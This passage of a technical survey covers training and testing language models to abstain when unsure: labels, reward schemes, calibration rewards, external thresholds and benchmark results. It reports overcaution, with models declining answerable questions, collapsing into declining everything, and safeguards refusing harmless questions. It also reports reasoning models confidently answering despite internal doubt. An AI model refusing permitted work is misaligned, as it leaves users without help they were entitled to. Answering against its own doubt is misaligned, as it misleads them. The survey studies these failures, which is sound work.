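The labels describe the model as it was before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning changes what the model can do. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the multiple-choice questions it already answered best. The probability it gave to the right option rose for 69% of the questions where that probability had initially been below 50%. The increase was not always large enough for a question to count as known, but where it was, a fixed set of labels would still teach the model to decline the question.

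The LLaMA-13B results above suggest how much this can matter. The original model would have got only about one in eight of the declined questions right, so most of the abstentions seemed justified for that model. But ordinary fine-tuning produced a model that got 66.5 of every 100 questions right. The cautious model answered only 44 of every 100, so the fine-tuned model must have got at least 22 of the other 56 right. Some of this improvement may come from learning the answer format that the grader expected, but even that would make the labels out of date.

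Similar questions with opposite labels also cause problems. Zhu and colleagues found many pairs of questions that the model represented almost identically, even though the target was an answer for one and "I don't know" for the other. They argue that such conflicts push the model to decline both. They cite a 2024 experiment in which training on right/wrong labels cut accuracy from 45.1% to 28.6% on TriviaQA and from 24.7% to 15.9% on Natural Questions. Whether those losses were worthwhile depends on λ and on how many errors the training also removed.

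Zhu and colleagues first fine-tune a copy of the model on questions it knows well, then drop any "I don't know" example on which the copy has improved. From the remaining examples, they keep the known questions with the most consistent answers and the unknown questions with the least consistent answers. They report that this reduces over-abstention. However, the final training uses different data, so it may change the model in ways that fine-tuning the copy did not reveal. Kapoor and colleagues expect the same difficulty if developers include confidence training in a model's main training, since the correct labels would keep changing.

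### Transfer, and the phrase without the judgment

Zhang and colleagues call abstention a "meta-skill" that carries over to new tasks, but their evidence is mixed. They scored how well each model's confidence ranked its right answers above its wrong ones. On multiple-choice subjects outside the training set, LLaMA-13B scored 77.4 with their method and 67.4 with ordinary fine-tuning. But on unfamiliar kinds of factual question, LLaMA-7B scored lower with their method, 74.6 against 78.1.

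Training a model to abstain can make it decline questions it could have answered, and correct abstention does not always carry over to new subjects. Yang and colleagues' version with one example per sample declined 15.9% of the TriviaQA questions that the original model had answered correctly, and 24.4% of such questions in another set. In *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), two models learned to abstain on questions about dates and periods. Fine-tuning on the easier questions increased correct abstentions on other subjects for both models, but fine-tuning on the harder ones did so only for the larger model.

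Model size also mattered in *You Only Pass Once* (2026). Researchers left a language model unchanged and trained a small classifier on its internal activations, with "cannot answer" as one of the classifier's outputs. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a classifier trained on one kind of question declined 91% of the answerable questions in one unfamiliar test and 70% in another. A classifier with different training caught only 8% of the unanswerable questions in a new test with the smaller model, but 85% with a 7-billion-parameter model.

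A model might also learn which topics it often gets wrong without learning to judge its own answers. To test this, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in their training data with wrong ones but kept the original right/wrong labels, so the model could learn only which questions were usually answered wrongly. Its confidence was still surprisingly useful, but much less so than after training on the real answers. Good confidence estimates therefore seem to draw on an ability to recognize hard questions and some ability to check answers. Checking answers needn't involve self-knowledge, since Mistral 7B was better at spotting LLaMA-2 7B's errors than LLaMA-2 7B was.

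Some training labels encourage the shortcut. Lin and colleagues gave all problems of the same type the same confidence label, so GPT-3 could learn to give a low confidence to 10 × 10 = 100 only because it usually failed at two-digit multiplication. Some tests can't detect the shortcut because they contain no answerable questions. Zhang and colleagues report that LLaMA-7B declined 97% of questions with absurd premises, such as why mice can catch cats, and 99% of questions about invented things, but a model that declined everything would score 100% on both sets.

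*Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a more demanding target reply, in which the model must decline to guess when a question has no reliable answer, then ask a clarifying question or name the missing information. A stock phrase would not meet this target, but a model could still learn to produce explanations that only sound plausible.

### How ordinary training examples affect abstention

Developers usually fine-tune on large mixed collections of requests and replies, few of which are meant to teach abstention. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated which of these examples still affect abstention. They used *influence functions*, which estimate how a model's behavior would change if one training example counted slightly more. For each of four models, with one to seven billion parameters, they ranked 64,000 ordinary examples by their estimated effect on abstention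 and selected the 1,600 that should strengthen it most and the 1,600 that should weaken it most.

In one example from the strengthening group, the user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the assistant declines because she is fictional. In one from the weakening group, the user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the assistant compares them confidently.

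The researchers retrained each model after deleting a selected group of training examples, doubling their weight, or rewriting only their replies. Deletion and doubling had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Influence functions predict the effect of a tiny change in weight, and these changes were large. Rewriting the replies as abstentions worked much better. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained afterwards.

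| Model | No change | 1,600 random replies rewritten | Strengthening group rewritten | Weakening group rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

The choice of examples mattered, since rewriting random ones had much less effect. The gains were largest for questions with no known answer and questions with a false premise, the two kinds the researchers had used to rank the examples. They were much smaller for questions that left out necessary details.

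Luo and colleagues' figures suggest that over-abstention was a bigger problem than the minor one they describe. In OLMo2-7B, rewriting the weakening group reduced the share of abstentions that were warranted from 77% to 68%. The share of all questions on which the model correctly chose whether to abstain stayed at 70%, so rewriting added about as many needless abstentions as justified ones. In the other three models, that share changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. Rewriting made the models abstain more often without making them much better at choosing which questions to decline.

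When the researchers instead rewrote the selected replies to answer rather than abstain, the models abstained less. The 1,600 examples were only 2.5% of the training data, so a developer could accidentally weaken abstention by training on a general-purpose dataset in which a small share of replies confidently answer unanswerable questions.

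## Training abstention with rewards and penalties

Fine-tuning on prepared replies relies on labels that go out of date as the model changes. Reinforcement learning avoids this by scoring the model's new answers throughout training. When a program can check the answers, researchers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. To train abstention, developers replace it with the three-valued scoring scheme described earlier, in which "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ.

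Many of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The model replies to the same question several times, and the method compares each reply's reward with the group's average. Training then makes replies with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Suppose one of four replies is right, two are wrong and one is "I don't know". The table shows each reply's reward minus the average.

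| Reply | Two-valued reward | Three-valued, λ = 1 | Three-valued, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +0.75 | +1.25 | +2.25 |
| Each wrong answer | −0.25 | −0.75 | −1.75 |
| "I don't know" | −0.25 | +0.25 | +1.25 |

The two-valued reward discourages the abstention as much as the wrong answers, while the three-valued reward encourages it. If the other three replies had all been right, the average reward would have been 0.75, and the abstention would have scored below it. The three-valued reward can therefore encourage abstention on hard questions and discourage it on easy ones, without anyone labeling the questions in advance.

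Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) saw both effects in *TruthRL* when they trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct with λ = 1. Abstention became more common in groups of replies with no right answer and less common in groups with at least one. Abstention almost disappeared when they used a two-valued reward instead. The next table gives their averages over four sets of factual questions, which the model answered using retrieved documents.

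| Training | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| R-Tuning (fine-tuning on "I don't know") | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| Two-valued reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-valued reward (TruthRL) | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Training with TruthRL produced about 8 fewer right answers and 29 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than training with the two-valued reward. The comparison with R-Tuning is less fair because, for that baseline, Wei and colleagues counted a question as unknown only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong. The model therefore learned to answer questions it would nearly always get wrong. Under TruthRL's reward, answering scores better than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

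### Reinforced Hesitation

TruthRL normally uses one penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each of several penalties, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. Each step of training works as follows:

1. Take a batch of 256 problems and add an instruction that permits "I don't know".
2. Have the model write eight replies to each problem.
3. Extract the final answer from each reply and give it 1, 0 or −λ points. A reply that the program can't read loses a further 0.5λ.
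4. Update the model so that the replies with above-average rewards become more likely.

They first tried this on Knights and Knaves puzzles, set on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The solver has to work out who is which from what the islanders say. The model, Qwen3-1.7B, trained on 80,000 puzzles with five to seven islanders, about a third of them hard. With no penalty, it almost never abstained and got about 15% wrong. With λ = 1, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the model declined about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones. (In later tests with randomly sampled replies, it got 77.5% right and declined 19.5%, which leaves 3% wrong or unreadable.)

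Training at λ = 10 was less smooth. After 80 steps, the model was declining 97% of the easy puzzles. By step 300, it was declining only 10% of them, but still more than 95% of the hard ones. The recovery suggests that the model hadn't lost the ability to solve easy puzzles, but a developer who stopped at step 80 would have had a nearly useless model.

At λ = 20, the model learned to decline every puzzle. This was a failure of training, because the same model could have learned a better policy. When the researchers scored the model trained at λ = 10 with a penalty of 20, it earned an average of 0.559 points per puzzle, while a model that never answers earns zero.

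In the puzzles, the model was partly learning when to stop working, which differs from learning to recognize that it lacks a fact. Its instructions told it to abstain if it couldn't reach a clear answer within 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text). Of 44 abstentions that the researchers examined, 59% cited time or effort, with phrases such as "This is taking too long."

The second test used the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B.

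| λ in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 6.05% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

Most of the reduction in wrong answers came with little loss of right ones. Raising λ from 0 to 1 removed about five wrong answers per 100 problems and lost only one right answer. Raising it from 5 to 10 removed another 2.5 wrong answers but lost 19 right ones, or nearly eight for each error avoided. That is still worthwhile if an error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good. The researchers used the same 2,538 problems to choose which version of each model to report and to test it, so the results may slightly overstate the models' performance.

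To see whether the abstentions were justified, Mohamadi and colleagues tested the λ = 0 model, which almost always answers, on the problems that the other models declined. It was right on only 34% of the 154 problems that the λ = 1 model usually declined, compared with 88.5% overall. It was right on 75% of the 878 problems that the λ = 10 model usually declined. The λ = 10 model therefore abstained mostly on problems that a similar model could solve, although answering them all would still have lost points at that penalty.

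On medical exam questions, where the difficulty is more often a missing fact, coverage fell much further. Qwen3-1.7B got 50% right when it answered everything. After training at λ = 5, it answered 7% of the questions and got 87% of those right. After training at λ = 10, it declined 99.6% of them. None of the medical models reached the 91% accuracy required at this penalty, so declining almost everything may have been the best available policy.

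### Why training can end in total abstention

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically how a model can stop answering questions that it would get right. If the model makes many errors early in training and the penalty for them is high, answering loses points on average. Training then makes the model less likely to answer questions in general, including easy ones. Once the model nearly always abstains, it rarely produces a right answer that could reverse the trend.

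Developers often add a KL penalty to the training objective to pull the model back toward its original behavior. Che and colleagues prove that under certain conditions this pull fades along with the reward signal. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative value toward zero, so training would appear to be making progress.

They tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mix of easy and hard factual questions where answering everything would lose points. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% on 500 easy questions not in the training data. When they made it answer those questions, it still got 94–97% right. When they repeated the training without the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 100%. A 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering and took more than 6,000 steps to recover. In these experiments the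 model chose between answering and refusing with its first token, so refusals in free-form replies may behave differently.

The standard form of GRPO creates another problem because it divides each reply's score by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose seven of eight replies are "I don't know" and the eighth is wrong. After the division, the wrong answer scores −√7, or about −2.65, whether the penalty λ is 1 or 9. A right answer in its place would score +2.65. In such groups, the penalty is effectively 1 and the confidence threshold for answering is 50%, whatever λ the developer chose. This doesn't affect TruthRL at its usual penalty of 1, and Reinforced Hesitation avoids it by using a variant of GRPO without the division.

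Che and colleagues recommend having the model answer every question and report its confidence during training, and applying a confidence threshold only when people use the model. Training didn't collapse in their experiments, and the share of questions on which the 1.5-billion-parameter model's confidence passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. A small classifier read this confidence from the model's internal activations, so the result doesn't show that the model could state its confidence in words.

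### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to put its confidence into words. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model reasons about a question, answers it, and then states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$R = c - (q-c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score for a single answer. Suppose the answer has a 70% chance of being right:

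| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | **0.49** |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.40 |

The honest report earns the most, and an error of 20 percentage points in either direction costs 0.04. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the average reward works out as

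$$p^2 - (q-p)^2,$$

which is highest when $q = p$. The top and bottom rows of the table also show how this reward relates to the three-valued one. If the model could state only 0% or 100%, it would earn 0 for the first and either 1 or −1 for the second, exactly as if it were choosing between abstaining and answering at λ = 1.

A model that reports its confidence honestly earns an average reward of $p^2$, where $p$ is the probability that its answer is right, so it also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. This depends on the first term in the reward, which scores correctness. With the Brier term alone, an answer given with an honest 70% confidence would average −0.21, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would score 0, the highest possible score. Che and colleagues add that $p^2$ is nearly flat close to zero, so the model has little incentive to improve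 on questions it almost always gets wrong. They suggest giving correctness more weight than the Brier term, and doubled the weight on correctness in their own experiments.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two of the supplied paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the examples so that the model would often lack the facts it needed. Rewarding only right answers produced 63.0% accuracy and an expected calibration error of 0.37. RLCR lowered the calibration error to 0.03 with almost the same accuracy, 62.1%. Asking the model rewarded only for right answers to reason about its uncertainty, without changing its reward, lowered its calibration error only to 0.34.

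On six other datasets, training with the reward for right answers raised calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46, while RLCR lowered it to 0.21. A separate classifier trained to judge the first model's answers did slightly worse than RLCR, at 0.24, and required a second large model. But RLCR still left an average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy, which is large, and the model could give high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

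In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) based the confidence reward on agreement among the model's own answers. The model answers a question ten times and marks each answer "sure" or "unsure". Another program groups the answers by meaning. The model earns a reward for marking an answer "sure" if its group contains at least five answers, or "unsure" if it contains fewer. After training, "unsure" counts as an abstention.

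In the earlier example about Lee Alvin DuBridge's field, the model answered "music" four times, "physics" three times and "law" three times. No answer came up five times, so labeling any of them "unsure" earns the confidence reward, even the right one, "physics". If "music" had come up six times, labeling it "sure" would have earned that reward even though the answer is wrong. An and Xu therefore add a separate reward for correctness, but it doesn't correct the confidence label.

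The models were trained on one dataset and given a combined score for keeping their right answers and abstaining on questions that the original model got wrong. With each answer judged separately, Llama3-8B scored 74.3 out of 100 on the training dataset, compared with 79.0 for R-Tuning. On three unfamiliar datasets it averaged 64.8, compared with 44.2 for R-Tuning and 57.2 for reinforcement learning with a single uncertainty score per question. Judging each answer separately seems to have helped the model on new kinds of questions but made it somewhat worse on the kind it was trained on.

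### Leaving the decision outside the model

Developers can also use a confidence estimate to decide, outside the model, whether to withhold an answer. Mohamadi and colleagues compared this approach with Reinforced Hesitation on MATH. They trained Qwen3.5-4B in the style of RLCR and withheld any answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold for the chosen λ.

| λ (threshold) | RLCR and threshold: right / wrong | Reinforced Hesitation: right / wrong |
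|---|---|---|
| 1 (50%) | 87.3% / 7.4% | 87.6% / 6.3% |
| 2 (67%) | 80.9% / 5.8% | 85.8% / 6.1% |
| 5 (83%) | 80.9% / 5.8% | 81.8% / 5.2% |
| 10 (91%) | 42.7% / 2.6% | 62.9% / 2.8% |

Reinforced Hesitation outscored RLCR at every penalty in the table, with by far the largest gap at λ = 10. Raising RLCR's confidence threshold from 67% to 83% changed almost nothing, but raising it to 91% removed nearly half the right answers. The model seems to have used only a few confidence levels, with many of its answers just below 91%. At λ = 10, RLCR would have scored about 23 points per 100 problems with the 83% threshold, instead of 17. Reinforced Hesitation scored about 35, so a better threshold would close only part of the gap.

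Two papers from October 2026 suggest the opposite. Terven and colleagues compared four reinforcement learning recipes for Qwen3-14B with two ways of screening the original model's answers. The simpler one filters answers by the adjusted confidence scores described earlier, which come from asking the model whether its own answer is true. The other uses the separate selector, which they trained on 8,000 graded answers. They averaged the TriviaQA results over thresholds of 65% and 85%.

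The filter answered 20.2% of the questions and got 23.0% of those wrong. The selector answered 30.9% and got 14.5% of those wrong. On the researchers' rescaled scoring, the selector earned 4.2 points per 100 questions, the filter 2.4 and the best reinforcement learning recipe 0.9. The selector still led the filter after a person checked some of the automatic grades.

The recipes differed in the number of replies per group, the number of thresholds the model practiced for each question, and whether the reward depended on the stated threshold. None of these changes brought a clear improvement, and results varied widely between repeated runs. Part of the difficulty is that training compares replies within a group. On Terven and colleagues' scale, if all eight replies are answers, a higher threshold lowers every reward by the same amount, so the comparison cancels it out. The threshold affects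 the comparison only in groups that contain both answers and abstentions.

Terven and colleagues used only 504 questions for reinforcement learning, to save time, but 2,000 for the selector, so their results aren't a fair comparison of reinforcement learning and selectors in general. Even with fewer questions, the 12 reinforcement learning runs took 23.7 hours, while the three selector runs took 1.9 hours, plus 1.8 hours to prepare candidate answers. For a developer with little computing power, the selector was clearly the better choice on TriviaQA.

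Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, a different group from the one behind R-Tuning, asked what abstention training contributes. A trained model can make fewer errors because it knows when to stay silent or because its answers have improved. To separate these, they compared methods at the same coverage $c$ and split the selective risk into parts:

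$$\text{risk} = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

Here $r_0$ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything, and $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of errors that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of abstentions on which the original model would have been wrong.

In the batch of 100 questions, the model that answers 80 abstains on 20 and would have got 14 of those wrong. So $G_{\text{dis}}$ is 70%, and if the answers don't change, the risk is 25.5/80 − (20/80) × 0.7, or 14.4%. If training also corrected four of the errors among the 80 answers, $G_{\text{ans}}$ would be 5% and the risk would fall to 9.4%, although the model would be no better at choosing when to abstain.

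The second kind of improvement explained TruthRL's advantage. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, 84.3% of TruthRL's abstentions were on questions the original model got wrong. An external filter that measured how much the meaning varied across sampled answers did equally well, at 84.6%. TruthRL's remaining advantage was an average gain of 5.1% from better answers.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the same models for accuracy alone, with a two-valued reward, and added an external filter afterwards. Their best version applied a small classifier to the model's internal activations. At the same coverage, its risk averaged 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and 8.1 lower than R-Tuning's. The lead over TruthRL depended on one model, Qwen3-8B, where the gap was 5 points; TruthRL was slightly ahead on average for the other two. Accuracy training also weakened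 some of the models' confidence signals, so the classifier had to learn from the newly trained model's answers.

Control was a clearer advantage. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, equivalent to moving the threshold from 25% to 75%. In eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, coverage changed by less than 5 percentage points. In the ninth, Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA, it rose from 38% to 46% as abstention became *more* rewarding. The division step in GRPO may partly explain these results, since it can cancel the size of a penalty. Reinforced Hesitation leaves out that step and responds much more strongly to λ, which fits this explanation, but the two methods also differ in their models, questions and range of penalties.

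### One model per penalty, one adjustable model or an external threshold

Training a separate model for every penalty takes a lot of compute. An alternative is to state the penalty, λ, in the prompt and train one model to adapt to it. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this on MATH, choosing λ at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. Raising the stated penalty from 0 to 10 increased abstention by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models. A model trained only at the average penalty, 3.6, did slightly better. A model can earn a good average reward by behaving as if λ were always 3.6, whatever the prompt states, and training seems to have produced roughly that behavior.

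Terven and colleagues found a similarly weak response to the stated threshold. When it rose from 65% to 85%, the share of TriviaQA questions answered fell by 2.0 percentage points for their model trained with varying penalties and by 2.2 points for a model with the same prompts but a fixed penalty.

| | One model per λ | One model told λ | External threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost | 138 GPU-hours for five medical models, plus 11.5 for their shared starting point | One training run | 3.6 hours for three selectors, including candidate answers |
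| Cost per question | One reply | One reply | One reply and a confidence check |
| Control after training | Switch to another trained model | Weak | Any threshold, immediately |
| Transfer to new questions | At λ = 5, accuracy when answering was 87.0% on familiar medical questions and 85.7% on a new set | Below zero on NQ-Open | Below zero on NQ-Open, though better than the simple filter |

The costs come from different models and hardware, so they give only a rough idea of scale. The evidence on transfer is mixed. The medical model stayed above its 83% threshold on a new set with much longer questions, but it answered only 6% of them, and both sets were multiple-choice medical exams. On NQ-Open, Terven and colleagues' reinforcement learning recipes all scored below zero, and so did their filter and selector.

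Separate models can also work in sequence. In one test on MATH, the λ = 10 model tried each problem first. Any problem it declined went to the λ = 5 model, and so on down to λ = 0. The sequence got 90.0% of problems right with an average of only 1.58 replies per problem, but wrong answers rose to 10.0%, close to the original 11.4%. Without the λ = 0 model, the sequence got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, much like the λ = 1 model on its own.

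For a service with several kinds of users, an external threshold is most practical because one model can serve them all. A separate model makes more sense where the penalty is high and unlikely to change, since Reinforced Hesitation had its largest advantage over thresholded confidence at λ = 10. If the questions change, an operator with an external threshold can recalibrate it by grading a few hundred new answers, while a model with abstention built in may need more training.

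## Testing whether the model abstains at the right times

A trained model may say "I don't know" more often without saying it in reply to the right questions. To check, a tester can follow four steps:

1. Collect answerable questions and unanswerable ones, such as questions about people who don't exist.
2. Ask the model all of them in mixed order.
3. Have a grader, usually another language model, mark each reply as right, wrong or an abstention.
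4. Go back to the answerable questions that the model declined, forbid it to abstain, and grade the answers it gives.

The last step separates justified abstentions from needless ones, but most of the tests described below leave it out.

Suppose a model faces two batches of 100 questions like the earlier one and answers only when it is at least 70% confident. The tester adds 50 unanswerable questions, and the model declines 30 of them.

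| Questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 137 | 23 | 40 | 200 |
| Unanswerable | 0 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| All | 137 | 43 | 70 | 250 |

When the tester makes the model answer the 40 answerable questions it declined, it gets 12 right and 28 wrong. The counts give four measures:

- *Coverage* is 180/250, or 72%.
- *Selective risk* is 43/180, or 23.9%.
- *Abstention recall*, the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines, is 30/50, or 60%.
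- *Over-abstention* is 12/149, or 8.1%, because the model could have got 149 questions right and declined 12 of them.

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) calculates over-abstention differently, counting every abstention on an answerable question, which would give 40/200, or 20%. But 28 of those 40 abstentions spared the user a wrong answer. Selective risk depends on the mix of questions. It is 14.4% on the answerable questions alone, but a tester can make the same model look much less reliable by adding unanswerable ones.

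### AbstentionBench and reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these tests. It combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, sorted into six overlapping kinds. The question about the dog comes from the paper, and the other examples are invented.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | How many species lived on Earth a billion years ago? |
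| False premise | Why did Einstein win two Nobel Prizes? |
| Stale | Who is world chess champion? (if the title has changed hands since the model's training) |
| Subjective | Is Rome nicer than Paris? |
| Underspecified context | My dog needs 5 mg/kg of prednisone. How much should I give her? |
| Underspecified intent | How far away is Springfield? |

More knowledge wouldn't help a model answer most of these questions. A good reply to the dog's owner asks how much the dog weighs, and Kirichenko and colleagues count that as abstention, along with caveats and corrections of a false premise. High recall on this test therefore shows that a model can detect flawed questions, but not that it can identify which facts it lacks.

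Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Model size made almost no difference, even between versions of Llama with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

Training models to reason at length before answering made them worse at abstaining. Researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found that abstention was 24% lower on average. It fell even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training helps most with answerable questions. The researchers made standard problems in these subjects unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. The reasoning models often made up the missing facts and solved the problem anyway. When one of them was allowed to reason for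 longer, it got more answerable problems right, but its abstention stayed the same or fell.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested published versions of the model Tülu 3 from successive stages of its training. Abstention improved on most kinds of question during fine-tuning and training on human preferences, then got worse during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The likely cause of the decline is the two-valued reward described earlier, which gives an abstention no more credit than a wrong answer.

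The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning, then gave a definite final answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models can recognize internally that a problem has no solution and still fail to say so. Failing to act on doubt should be easier to fix than failing to detect missing information. Abstention increased when the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) listed situations that call for it, and precision, the share of abstentions that were warranted, fell only slightly.

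### Where current models stand

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, focus on missing knowledge. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and their test has 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models can't search the web, and their instructions tell them to answer only if confident. The score is

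$$100 \times \frac{\text{right} - \text{wrong}}{\text{all questions}},$$

which sets the error penalty λ at 1. Abstentions and partly correct answers earn nothing.

When Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, and a model that declined every question would have come fourth. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44. Version 1.1, released in October, dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. On November 1, the leaders on version 1.1 were Gemini 4 Carbon with 54, Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

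Much of the improvement came from knowing more. The highest share of right answers on the original version rose from 39% in November 2025 to 57% in April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, and 67% in September. Artificial Analysis also publishes a *hallucination rate*, which is the share of wrong answers among all replies that weren't fully right. Combining these figures shows how differently two of the leaders earn their scores. (The percentages are approximate, and selective risk here leaves out partly correct answers.)

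| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Selective risk | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% | 46 | 2 |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly but seldom abstains. It would score higher than Gemini 4 Carbon if errors had no penalty, but at λ = 3 it would do little better than a model that declined everything. On the original version, when Fable 5.1 didn't give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 49% for Claude 4.1 Opus almost a year earlier. The questions that Fable 5.1 still misses are probably harder, so this doesn't prove that it has become worse at abstaining, but its higher score didn't come from abstaining more. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the same pattern in the previous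 model, Claude Fable 5, which had the highest overall score but ranked 15th on avoiding wrong answers.

Anthropic's own tests also show that newer models don't always abstain more than older ones. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without access to sources. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was lower by less than the margin of error. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, got 60.1% right on a set of hard questions and was unsure on 12.9%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an earlier system card. The remaining 27% were wrong, which is nearly a third of the answers it gave.

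Safety refusals complicate the results for Claude Fable. Its safeguards block some harmless questions, which another Claude model answers in the scores above. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test, and that it ranked much lower where testers counted refusals as failures. Testers who counted them as abstentions would make the opposite mistake, crediting the model for recognizing uncertainty when its safeguards had blocked the question.

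The hallucination rate can mislead when it appears alone. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the original version, at 1%. A model that knows almost nothing can achieve such a rate by declining almost every question. A model with a fairly low rate can still give unreliable answers. Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% of the questions right in 2025 and had a hallucination rate of 26%, or about 22 wrong answers for every 16 right ones. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the revised version, at 4%, but its score wasn't among the top three, so it can't have got more than about 48% right.

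### Whether models follow a stated penalty

AA-Omniscience uses a single penalty, so it can't show whether a model becomes more careful as the penalty for errors rises. Mohamadi and colleagues tested this with the 11 leading models mentioned earlier, which almost never abstained. These 2025-generation models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, typically got more than 10% of questions wrong. Their error and abstention rates changed little as the stated penalty rose from 1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model that got 10% of answers wrong would score about −900 points per 100 questions, while a model that declined every question would score zero. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

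Some models abstain often when told about a penalty, but they are not necessarily applying it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, studied 12 versions, saved at different stages of training, of four small open models with three to eight billion parameters. The prompts stated a confidence threshold of 50%, 75% or 90%, equivalent to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. Some prompts also told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table shows the average share of 500 factual questions on which the models abstained.

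| Prompt | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, adding the extra line to the prompt raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% didn't increase abstention with either prompt, and without the line, abstention fell by 5.5 percentage points. Without the line, the models also declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a stricter one on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one model did so on 40%. This is inconsistent unless the threshold also changed the model's estimate of how likely it was to be right.

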